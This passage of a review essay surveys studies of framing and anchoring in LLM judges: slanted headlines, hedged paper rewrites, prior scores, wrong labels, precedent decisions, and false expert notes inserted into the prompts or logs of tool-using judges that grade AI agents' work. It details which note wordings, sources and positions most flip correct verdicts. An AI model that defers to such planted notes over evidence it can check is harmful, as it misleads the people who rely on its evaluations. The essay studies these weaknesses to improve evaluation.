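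This is encouraging for the supplier audit, where the question also has a definite answer. But the trials were a random sample from leading journals, and many of the failed trials had honest conclusions. Koechli and colleagues did not run a round with the results but without the conclusion, so it is impossible to say whether the conclusion caused the three mistakes o1 still made when given the whole abstract.

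### Headlines with and without the article

A headline is a summary that many systems read on its own. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested how its wording affects four Chinese models: DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0. They took 30 real and 30 invented events and wrote five headlines for each:

- an objective one, as the baseline;
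- one with a negative verb;
- one with emotional wording and an approximate number;
- one that put the event in a positive light;
- one that restated the baseline in the passive voice.

The models rated, on five-point scales, how misleading the headline was and how severe the event was.

Emotional headlines raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. The shifts were similar for real and invented events, so the models' memories of the news can't explain much of the effect.

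The models also rated the slanted headlines as more misleading. A negative verb raised the rating by between 0.33 points (LongCat) and 1.06 points (DeepSeek). For twenty human raters, the difference was 0.76 points on the real events. The higher ratings are reasonable, since a slanted headline probably is more misleading than a neutral one. As with spin, the models detected the slant, but it still affected their judgments of the event.

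Models that rated slanted headlines as more misleading may have been slightly less swayed by them when rating severity. Zhou and Zhang also used 29 pairs of headlines from real news outlets, with one objective and one manipulative headline in each pair. DeepSeek's ratings of the two types differed the most in misleadingness (1.32 points) and the least in severity (0.19). Dots's ratings differed less in misleadingness (0.76) and the most in severity (0.54). With only four models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

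When the models received the article along with the headline, the bias in their severity ratings fell by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. The remaining bias is more troubling than the bias the article removed. A model that sees only a headline containing "horrific" can reasonably expect a severe event, because it has no other evidence and whoever wrote the word had presumably read the story. Once the model has the article, that reason mostly disappears.

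If the percentages apply to the emotional headlines, the remaining bias is about 0.16 points for DeepSeek, 0.18 for Dots, 0.26 for LongCat and 0.35 for MiMo. Zhou and Zhang report no confidence intervals for these figures, and they warn that an analysis that accounted for differences between events might change them.

Some of the remainder may have a more innocent explanation. The emotional headlines also changed a number from exact to approximate, so the headline and the article may have disagreed slightly about the facts. Severity is also partly a matter of opinion, so a judge can't determine it from an article the way it can determine from a table of passes and failures whether a supplier meets a standard. The full facts were available in this condition, but the headlines exaggerated them rather than flatly contradicting them. A judge might notice a contradiction more easily than an exaggeration,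 and so be less affected by it.

### Confident and hedged papers

The facts varied slightly in both the abstracts and the headlines. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to keeping them constant. The researchers took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, half of which had been accepted. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways: in the style of a native English speaker, in that of a fluent non-native speaker, with more confidence, and with less confidence.

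Confidence here depends on hedges such as "may", "suggests" and "likely", which weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters such as "clearly" and "certainly", which strengthen it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues prompted for rewrites that left results, numbers, citations and technical terms unchanged, then checked them with several automatic measures of similarity. About 80% of sentences were unchanged in the confident versions and 72% in the hedged ones.

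Six models reviewed the papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference between native and non-native style made no significant difference to their overall scores. Confidence did:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average, confident | Average, hedged | Average, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.68 |
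| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.74 | 4.52 | 5.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.24 | 6.73 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.02 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.12 | 5.34 | 6.28 |

The average differences are below one point, but they can change whether a paper is accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of papers, and the reverse for 2.8%. Some flips would happen anyway, because a model's score for the same paper varies between runs. The native and non-native versions give a rough idea of how many, since Sonnet accepted only the native version for 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version for 8.5%.

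Macharla Vasu and colleagues say that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but their results fit a penalty for hedging better. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. Sonnet and Gemini scored the originals above both rewrites. The rewrites also dropped every mention of an appendix, which might have made the papers look less complete. The hedged versions were also much further from normal academic prose, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

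A follow-up experiment with GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini changed the hedges and boosters separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores, while removing the boosters from them lowered only Sonnet's. Adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered all three models' scores, perhaps because a text that mixes "clearly" with "possibly" reads badly.

All six reviewers gave the confident versions of the papers higher marks for strength of evidence than the hedged versions, although the evidence was the same in both. A hedge can be informative, because an author who writes "the method may improve accuracy" instead of "the method improves accuracy" could know of a weakness that the results don't show, and the reviewers couldn't know that these hedges came from a rewriting model. But they also had the methods and the tables, so they could have judged the evidence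 directly.

This study varied tone and held the facts nearly fixed. The reviewers saw the text, equations and tables, but not the figures or appendices. The result is a framing effect, because nothing in the papers' facts contradicted the new wording and none of the rewriting prompts asked for a sentence saying that the paper was good. As with the decision models, doing well on ordinary material gave little protection. Sonnet's scores were closer to those of human reviewers than the humans' scores were to each other, yet Sonnet had the most lopsided preference for confident papers.

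### Claims of novelty and claims that no longer fit the results

Some papers also contain explicit praise of their own work, such as "This is a highly novel contribution." Such a sentence states a verdict, which "clearly" does not, and it is closer to the auditor's remark. The evidence on such sentences is thinner. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five LLM reviewers generally gave higher scores to papers with assertive claims of novelty and lower scores to papers with cautious ones, although the effect varied by model. It also describes a study by Yang and colleagues of more than 500 unpublished papers, in which AI reviewers gave higher scores after changes to the abstracts, contribution statements and discussions, even though the methods and results stayed the same. Edits like these can change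 both the tone and the stated verdict, so they can't show which matters more.

A reviewer might reasonably give a claim of novelty some weight, because novelty depends on other papers that it may not have seen. Whether a conclusion follows from the results is a different matter, since the reviewer can check that within the paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested exactly this. They took nearly 150 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing and had a model damage the reasoning in one of three places:

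- In the main finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- In a conclusion, by adding a result that the experiments never produced.
- In a result, by weakening or reversing it so that the conclusion drawn from it no longer followed.

The third kind of edit is the closest match in this literature to an audit report that praises a failing supplier. In one paper, for example, the model changed a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807 in both the table and the text. The reviewer could therefore see the facts that contradicted the paper's claims.

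Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the damaged papers with reviews of the originals. They measured how often the reviews discussed soundness, how positive their comments were and what scores they gave. The damage had no significant effect on the reviews.

Some of the edits were probably too slight to matter. A drop from 0.907 to 0.807 might weaken a claim without undermining the whole paper, and reviewers have much else to comment on. But the edits targeted each paper's most important findings, so one would expect at least a small fall in scores across that many papers. The automatic reviewers were 2025 systems, and newer models may check a paper's reasoning more carefully.

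These findings are similar to those of the style experiment, in which the scores changed with the hedging even though the papers' results stayed the same. LLM reviewers may rely mostly on a paper's description of its results and seldom check it against the tables, which would explain both findings. A simpler possibility is that the reviewers are bad at reading tables, whatever the surrounding text. Deleting the claims from the damaged papers would test this by showing whether the reviewers then noticed the errors in the results.

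## Earlier scores and decisions shown to the judge

Experimenters who rewrite an abstract or a paper can rarely be sure that they have changed only the wording. The effect of earlier scores and decisions is easier to test, because the judge often receives them in a line of metadata separate from the document. Experimenters can add, remove or change that line without altering the document.

In some pipelines, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and a draft that scores too low goes back for revision. When the judge scores the new draft, the old score may still be in the prompt. Some systems also search a company's records for similar past decisions to help a model decide a new case.

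### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, simulated the revision loop. They chose 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each. They asked for competent but unexceptional work, and regenerated answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. Each model judged the same 20 texts under three conditions:

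- No metadata, only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- A notice that the answer was a revision.
- The revision notice with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, drawn at random from 0 up to 3.99.

The prior scores were always below 4 because, in a loop like this, an accepted draft does not come back.

Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated every judgment 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is) and obtained 185,271 valid evaluations. The repetition makes the average score for each text precise, but there were only 20 texts, so they calculated their intervals by resampling the texts. The table compares the condition with all the metadata to the condition with none.

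| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | -0.706 | -1.139 to -0.245 | -22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.411 | -0.457 to -0.361 | -14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.269 | -0.326 to -0.221 | -4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.254 | -0.298 to -0.208 | -3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | -0.233 | -0.324 to -0.150 | -8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | -0.072 | -0.130 to -0.001 | -5.7 |
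| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.025 | -0.050 to -0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.009 | -0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models, all of which are now old, gave lower scores, although the drop was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Claude and GPT-4.1 were affected the most, and the smallest Llama was affected more than the two larger ones.

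Small shifts in score mattered when many scores were close to the acceptance mark. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly 6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as far, but its acceptance rate changed less.

Scores for code review barely moved (-0.047 on average), while scores for factual answers fell the most (-0.338). Judges can check both kinds of work for themselves, so being able to check doesn't reliably stop a prior score from influencing them.

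Another possible explanation is that scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 pairs of model and text whose average score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these pairs, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227 points, so a ceiling can't fully explain the decline.

The judges did not know that the scores were random, and a low score for an earlier draft is some reason to expect a weak revision. But it is not much of a reason when the judge can read the whole revision, because the score presumably belongs to a different draft and somebody has since tried to fix the problems.

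### The number and the rest of the metadata

If the judges were anchoring on the prior score, a score of 1 should lower their ratings more than a score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible first digit of its score.

Without metadata, GPT-4.1 gave "5" a probability of 92.6% and "4" a probability of 7.4%. Adding metadata with a low prior score raised the probability of "4" to almost exactly 100%, and the exact value of the prior score made hardly any difference. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern on the same text, and two larger Llama models barely reacted to the metadata.

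This is weaker evidence against anchoring than it looks, because scores of 4.1 and 4.9 start with the same digit, so the probability of "4" can stay at 100% while the score moves. On a different text, a summary, GPT-4.1's score clearly did depend on the prior score, rising by 0.267 points for each additional point. That slope is w in the simple model of anchoring, s + w(a − s). With s, the score without metadata, at 4.245 and a, the prior score, averaging 2.475, the model predicts an average drop of 0.47 points. The actual drop was 0.43. GPT-4.1 therefore behaved much as anchoring predicts on the summary, but more as if it were penalising any failed earlier attempt on the creative piece. One text of each kind is too few to tell which behaviour is typical.

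The design also can't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the other metadata. The prompts with a prior score included an attempt number, and "Attempt: 4" might lower a judge's rating by itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. They didn't test high prior scores, so their results don't show whether a prior score of 5 would raise a judge's rating. Other researchers have begun to look for anchoring in models' internal circuits, as in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026).

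### Wrong labels on compliance messages

A lower score for a decent piece of creative writing isn't necessarily an error, so Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a second experiment on 441 cases from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. Humans had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A classifier based on Llama 3 8B had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

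GPT-4.1 judged the cases again, with and without a wrong label in the metadata. For the 222 cases the classifier had got wrong, the wrong label was the one the classifier had given. For the other 219, Kapetanovic and colleagues picked one of the two wrong labels at random.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | No metadata | Wrong label in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was wrong (222 cases): correct | 21.62% | 11.26% |
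| Classifier was wrong (222 cases): same wrong label | 65.77% | 81.53% |
| Classifier was right (219 cases): correct | 76.26% | 68.49% |
| Classifier was right (219 cases): assigned wrong label | 11.42% | 18.72% |

The wrong label roughly halved the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected. A revision notice without a label had no such effect (22.97% corrected). The classifier and GPT-4.1 without metadata both got 167 cases right. With the metadata, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict to the assigned wrong label in 17 of them (10.18%). These harmful flips look like overrides, although some could be chance differences between two calls to the same model.

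This result is better evidence than the numerical scores that the earlier verdict itself changed the judgments. An attempt number might make a judge harsher, but it contains no information about which of two wrong labels to choose. Accuracy on the 219 cases fell by 7.76 points while agreement with the assigned label rose by 7.31, so nearly all of the lost correct verdicts changed to the label in the prompt.

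GPT-4.1 judged these cases poorly even without metadata. Going by the percentages, it agreed with the humans on 215 of the 441 cases, slightly fewer than the old classifier did. The same label might have less influence on a judge that could work out the answer itself. The experiment also never included a correct label, so we can't tell from it how many wrong judgments an accurate earlier verdict would have corrected.

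*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim in words can also change the verdict of a judge that can inspect the evidence.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions. One required it to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before giving a verdict. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table shows the results for the summary and for the 219 cases that the classifier had labelled correctly.

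| Instructions | Change in the summary's score | Compliance accuracy, no metadata | Compliance accuracy, wrong label | Correct verdicts changed to the assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | -0.43 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | -0.63 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Warning | -0.46 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 4.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not help in either test. It made the drop in the summary's score about 50% larger, and it lowered accuracy on the compliance cases even without a misleading label. The difference between 10.2% and 13.4% is too small to show that reasoning made the label more influential.

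With the warning, average accuracy on the compliance cases no longer fell. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score stopped varying with the prior score but stayed about as far below its score without metadata as before. The warning seems to have stopped the model from using the number, but not from marking down resubmitted work in general. It also raised GPT-4.1's scores both with and without metadata. The average with metadata rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the acceptance mark, so a user who looked only at that figure might think the warning had solved the problem.

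Both instructions did better on the 222 cases that the classifier had got wrong. With the wrong label present, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.52% of the errors under either instruction, twice the rate under the ordinary prompt. But the label still lowered the correction rate. Without it, GPT-4.1 corrected 36.94% of the errors when reasoning step by step and 29.73% with the warning.

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), asking a model to review its own verdict in a second call made results worse for nearly all combinations of model and prompt, although GPT-4o's results worsened very little. The surest remedy is to leave out irrelevant metadata whenever the workflow allows it, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend.

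### Rejected papers and a rejected novelist

People also score work lower when they are told that someone else rejected it. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, to review 19 machine-learning papers. Reviewers who were told that their paper was a resubmission rejected by a similar venue scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30) than reviewers who were not. As a share of the scale, that is about the same as GPT-4.1's average drop and somewhat smaller than Claude's, though a rejection and a low score are different cues.

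Other reviewers' scores can also influence experienced reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical faculty scored grant applications and then saw random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Afterward, 47% of the faculty changed their own score, all but one of them toward the scores they were shown. They may have been trying to reach a consensus, which grant panels usually expect, rather than changing their minds about the application.

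An informal test suggests that mentioning earlier rejections can affect a language model's judgment even when the text is very long. The essay *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"* describes asking Gemini 3 to grade the essayist's own 450,000-word novel from 0 to 100. The model gave it 87. When the essayist added one sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the grade fell to 35.

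The essay reports only one run of each prompt, so we don't know how much the grade would vary if the same prompt were run again. There is also no correct grade for a novel, and 14 rejections are weak evidence about an author's writing. But it's hard to see how the rejections could justify a 52-point drop from a reader who had just finished the book.

### Assimilation and contrast

In all these examples, the judgment moved toward the earlier verdict. Psychologists call this assimilation, and anchoring is one form of it. The opposite is contrast, in which a judgment moves away from what the judge has just seen. A supplier that passed five of eight checks may look worse to a judge that has just read about three suppliers with perfect records. If the judge instead reads only that the company approved the last three suppliers, assimilation would make the judge more likely to approve this one.

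Earlier experiments found both effects in LLM judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had models score a text on several qualities in one reply, and their score for one quality moved the next score toward it. Some of that is reasonable, because a coherent text is often good in other ways too, but the effect was strong enough to make the scores less accurate. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) had models rate the relevance of documents in batches. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model generally gave documents lower scores after highly relevant ones, a contrast effect.

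It isn't always clear which effect an experiment has found. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, yes/no questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. The models judged each item alone or after 5 to 50 other items in the same conversation, whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and the average shift was about twice as large for items the model had been most uncertain about.

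Temkit concludes that the models drifted toward their own earlier answers, and toward "no" even after a balanced history, but the reported numbers don't fit this conclusion. The average score after a mostly-"no" history was -0.113, and by the paper's definition, a negative score in that condition means that the model said "no" less often than before. In a follow-up with two small models, mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories both raised the probability of "yes". The experiment shows that a judge's history can change its verdicts, but it doesn't establish the direction of the change. Temkit's advice to judge each item in a fresh conversation is sensible either way.

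### Past cases with their decisions switched

A past case contains facts and a decision, and the two may have different effects. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and the decisions separately. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Best Buy's return rules, and wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four tries and denied in others.

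Each request had six near-copies with a few details changed so that, under the policy, three should have been approved and three denied. DeepSeek then decided the original request with one set of three shown as past cases. The recorded decisions on those cases were all "approve", all "deny" or absent.

In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a cooperative game after an update removed the cooperative mode. The customer had bought it 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. Steam guarantees refunds within 14 days for games played for less than 2 hours, and reviews other requests individually. The three past cases that could be denied contained the same complaint, but one was about in-game currency, one came from a customer banned for cheating, and one came from a customer who had played for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the original request in one of six tries without past cases, in none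 when the recorded decisions were "deny", and in all six when they were "approve".

The approval rates over all 65 requests show the effects of the decisions and the facts:

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that merit approval | Past cases that merit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. Switching the recorded decisions in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 percentage points, averaged over the two sets of facts, so its judgments assimilated to those decisions. The facts had the opposite effect when no decisions were recorded. DeepSeek then approved 26.2 points fewer requests when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points.

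An experiment with only correctly labelled cases would have missed most of this. It would have found a difference of about 15 points (44.1% versus 28.7%), because the effects of the decisions and the facts partly cancel out. A developer might conclude that past cases have a modest and sensible influence, and not notice that one wrong record could do much more damage.

Following a recorded decision is sometimes justified. Where a policy leaves room for discretion, past decisions show how strictly the company applies it, and customers reasonably expect consistent treatment. But if DeepSeek had been inferring how lenient the company was, decisions on other requests under the same policy should have had much the same effect. When Yao and colleagues showed it decisions on near-copies of a different request, switching those decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points. DeepSeek seems to have been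 copying decisions from cases that closely resembled the one it was judging.

### Why good cases made a request look worse

The effect of the facts was almost as strong when the near-copies were of a different request (22.3 points), unlike the effect of the decisions. Yao and colleagues suggest that strong past cases may raise the standard for the next one, which they call a contrast bias, or that the model may use the past cases to work out what the request lacks. For example, when three past customers played for less than 2 hours, it is easier to see that a customer who played for 3 hours exceeded the limit.

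Under the second explanation, the model might be correcting a mistake. To check, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests using only the policies. If the past cases exposed real defects, they should have lowered approval mainly for requests that the people would deny. But the effect was 24.6 points for requests that the people approved and 23.3 points for those they denied. The intervals around these figures are wide, but there is no sign that the facts of the past cases moved DeepSeek toward the right answer.

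That result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A model could correctly identify something missing from a request but give its absence too much weight when the policy doesn't make it decisive. Yao and colleagues point out that using past cases that qualify under an unrelated rule would help distinguish them, because those cases show nothing that the request lacks. A contrast bias would still lower approval of the request with those cases.

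### Clear cases and wrong records

DeepSeek could have decided most of these requests either way, so the past cases could easily influence it. Yao and colleagues also tested 72 mostly clearer cases, using near-copies of other requests as the past cases. Switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 points for the close calls in the same test.

The supplier audit compares a count of passes with a threshold, so it is more like another set of 24 cases that each took one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% of these right without past cases, 93.8% when the past cases had correct decisions and 81.2% when the decisions were wrong. The wrong decisions did no visible harm compared with having no past cases, but with so few cases, even the gap between 93.8% and 81.2% could be due to chance.

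Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of the recorded decisions from 55.1 to 37.5 points on a set of invented policies. Reasoning also made it much stricter in general, which may account for some of the reduction. When shown no past cases, it approved 25.0% of the requests with reasoning and 54.4% without it.

Yao and colleagues then tested the effect of errors in a company's records. They reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases and used a keyword search to pick three cases for each request. DeepSeek's decisions moved 18.3 points toward the errors when the reversed cases were chosen at random, and 40.2 points when they were the cases the search ranked highest.

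Having a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts alone reduced the shift to 10 points or less. This method fell short of the goal Yao and colleagues had set in advance for a measure that also counted the checking model's own mistakes. Hiding the recorded decisions worked about as well against random errors, with a shift of 2.9 points, but the shift was 16.7 points when the errors were in the top-ranked cases. A majority vote over four calls to DeepSeek left the shift almost unchanged, presumably because all four calls included the same wrong records.

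## A reviewer's note against evidence the judge can check

Most of the judges described so far could read only the prompt. A judge that can open a database or run a program's tests has much better evidence than somebody's opinion of the work, so it should be harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues gave four such judges a one-sentence note that contradicted their verdicts. The most affected judge reversed about 40% of its correct verdicts.

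### Judges with tools

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an agentic judge as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify a particular point or reassess a judgment using another check's findings. In the supplier audit, an agentic judge could read the auditor's table and also query the company's own delivery records.

Tools make judges more accurate. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 logs of AI agents working on 155 tasks and had models judge whether the agents had succeeded. Judges with tools had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the logs. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing real successes and counting failures as successes. The judges with tools still averaged only 0.72.

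Brown and colleagues used three parts of AJ-Bench and two other sets of tasks:

- Postgres, where agents change a database.
- Filesystem, where they sort and edit files.
- Deep Search, where they answer research questions from the web.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work at a command line.
- SWE-Bench Verified, where they fix reported bugs in software.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The Opus model appears as 4.6 in the paper's introduction and one appendix, and as 4.7 almost everywhere else. Each judge read the agent's full log, used tools to inspect the finished work, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

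### A note that always disagrees

Each judge assessed about 980 items three times without a note, and the majority of the three verdicts served as the control. It then assessed each item three more times with a one-sentence note added to the system prompt. If the control verdict was "success", the note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently found some requirements unmet. If the control verdict was "failure", it said the expert had found all the requirements met. The note always contradicted the control verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict was right.

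The table gives the harmful flip rate, as a share of the correct control verdicts:

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

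The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches Opus's average. Some individual cells are higher, but the highest, 77%, is only 36 of 47 verdicts. The SWE-Bench figures are based on nearly 400 correct verdicts per judge.

More accurate judges were again not reliably better at resisting the note. Without it, Opus was the most accurate judge, at 76.3%, and the others were within six points. If the note appeared only on the items Opus had judged correctly, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's would fall from 74.7% to 66.8%. Sonnet may have had an advantage, because it had produced the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench work, and models tend to favour their own output.

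Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge correctly passes a piece of work in 70% of runs. The majority of three runs would then be "pass" 78% of the time, so a second set of three would reverse a correct "pass" 22% of the time even without a note. Brown and colleagues did not run a second set without the note, so we don't know how many of the flips would have happened anyway. The number is probably small on SWE-Bench, where Sonnet changed only 3% of its correct verdicts.

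The answer key is mostly reliable, since scripts or tests can check a database, a set of files or a bug fix. For Deep Search, Shi and colleagues relied on human annotators, and some of the "harmful" flips there look like disagreements about how strictly to grade. In one task, an agent had to identify instruments in the Metropolitan Museum. It called one a huqin, a family of Chinese fiddles, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is one member of that family. Two of the judge's three control runs accepted this answer, and all three runs with the note rejected it. The answer key lists it as correct, but a strict examiner might disagree.

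### Wording, source and position

Brown and colleagues then varied the note one property at a time, using only Sonnet and a more sensitive measure than pass or fail. Sonnet read the log of a failed task and marked which kinds of error it found from a list of seven or nine. The note named every kind on the list. If Sonnet marked two of seven kinds without the note and five with it, the note had added three of the remaining five, an effect of 60%.

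| Property | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the errors are present | 65.2% |
| | Asks the judge to verify whether they are | 21.6% |
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | Reviewer | 68.5% |
| | None given | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier LLM judge | 38.1% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "Likely" | 40.9% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35.3% |
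| | "Possibly" | 21.9% |
| Position | System prompt | 77.2% |
| | User message after the log | 65.6% |
| | One line in the log | 43.2% |
| | Twenty-five lines in the log | 42.0% |

The assertion and the request named the same errors, but the assertion had three times the effect, so Sonnet was responding to the claim and not just to the mention of the errors. Phrasing the notes as commands made less difference. A command to treat the errors as present had an effect of 46.2%, and a command to check for them had an effect of 23.9%. Some of the effect of a request to check may be an improvement, because Sonnet could have found real errors that it had missed. There was no answer key for the kinds of error, so these percentages measure how much the notes influenced Sonnet's judgments, not how many mistakes they caused.

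The judge gave more weight to an expert than to a machine, which fits deference. An unsigned note had more effect than one from an automated checker, so naming a source can also weaken a claim. Text-only judges behave somewhat differently. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), they favoured experts most, followed by humans, language models and unknown sources. But the labels in that study gave the source of the answers that the judges compared, and an answer by an unknown author differs from an unsigned verdict on an answer. The judges almost never mentioned the label when they explained their choices.

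The row for the single line in the log is the most relevant to the supplier audit, because the auditor's sentence is also part of the material. The line had a little over half the effect of the same words in the system prompt, and repeating it 25 times did not increase the effect. Models learn to treat the system prompt as instructions from whoever deployed them, which may explain some of the words' influence there. But the line in the log appeared as one of the agent's own messages, so the apparent speaker changed along with the position.

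### Condemning good work and approving bad work

For the pass/fail verdicts, the direction of the note mattered as well. On four of the five sets of tasks, a note that reported failure reversed more correct verdicts than a note that reported success:

| Tasks | Good work failed | Bad work passed |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 28% | 5% |
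| SWE-Bench | 21% | 36% |

The scoring rule could produce this pattern. One unmet requirement is enough to fail a task, so a judge can agree with a negative note by finding one minor fault, but it has to explain away every defect to agree with a positive one. Brown and colleagues suggest that SWE-Bench is the exception because its logs contain passing tests that the agent had run, and it is hard to persuade a judge to disregard a passing test. They also mention that the models may have seen the benchmark in training.

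"Overall, the supplier performed well" is a positive note, so by these figures it should mislead a judge less than a sentence that condemns a good supplier. It is also vaguer than the expert's note. The closest note the researchers tested was a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work but thought the agent might not have finished it. This remark and its positive counterpart reversed 11% of correct verdicts when every combination of judge and task set counts equally, and 8% when every item does. The expert's note reversed 31% and 26% by the same measures. Chance flips could account for a larger share of the weaker remark's effect because that effect is smaller.

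### How the judges went wrong

A judge can end up agreeing with a false note in several ways, and Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three categories:

- Over-trust: the judge investigated much as before and reached the same conclusion, but reversed its verdict to match the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence, or a requirement that the task did not contain.
- Under-investigation: the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

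In one case of over-trust, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With an expert's note that the agent had definitely failed, the judge again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then tried to reconcile this with the expert's claim, checked the records again, and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7. It wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and listed the expert's verdict as evidence.

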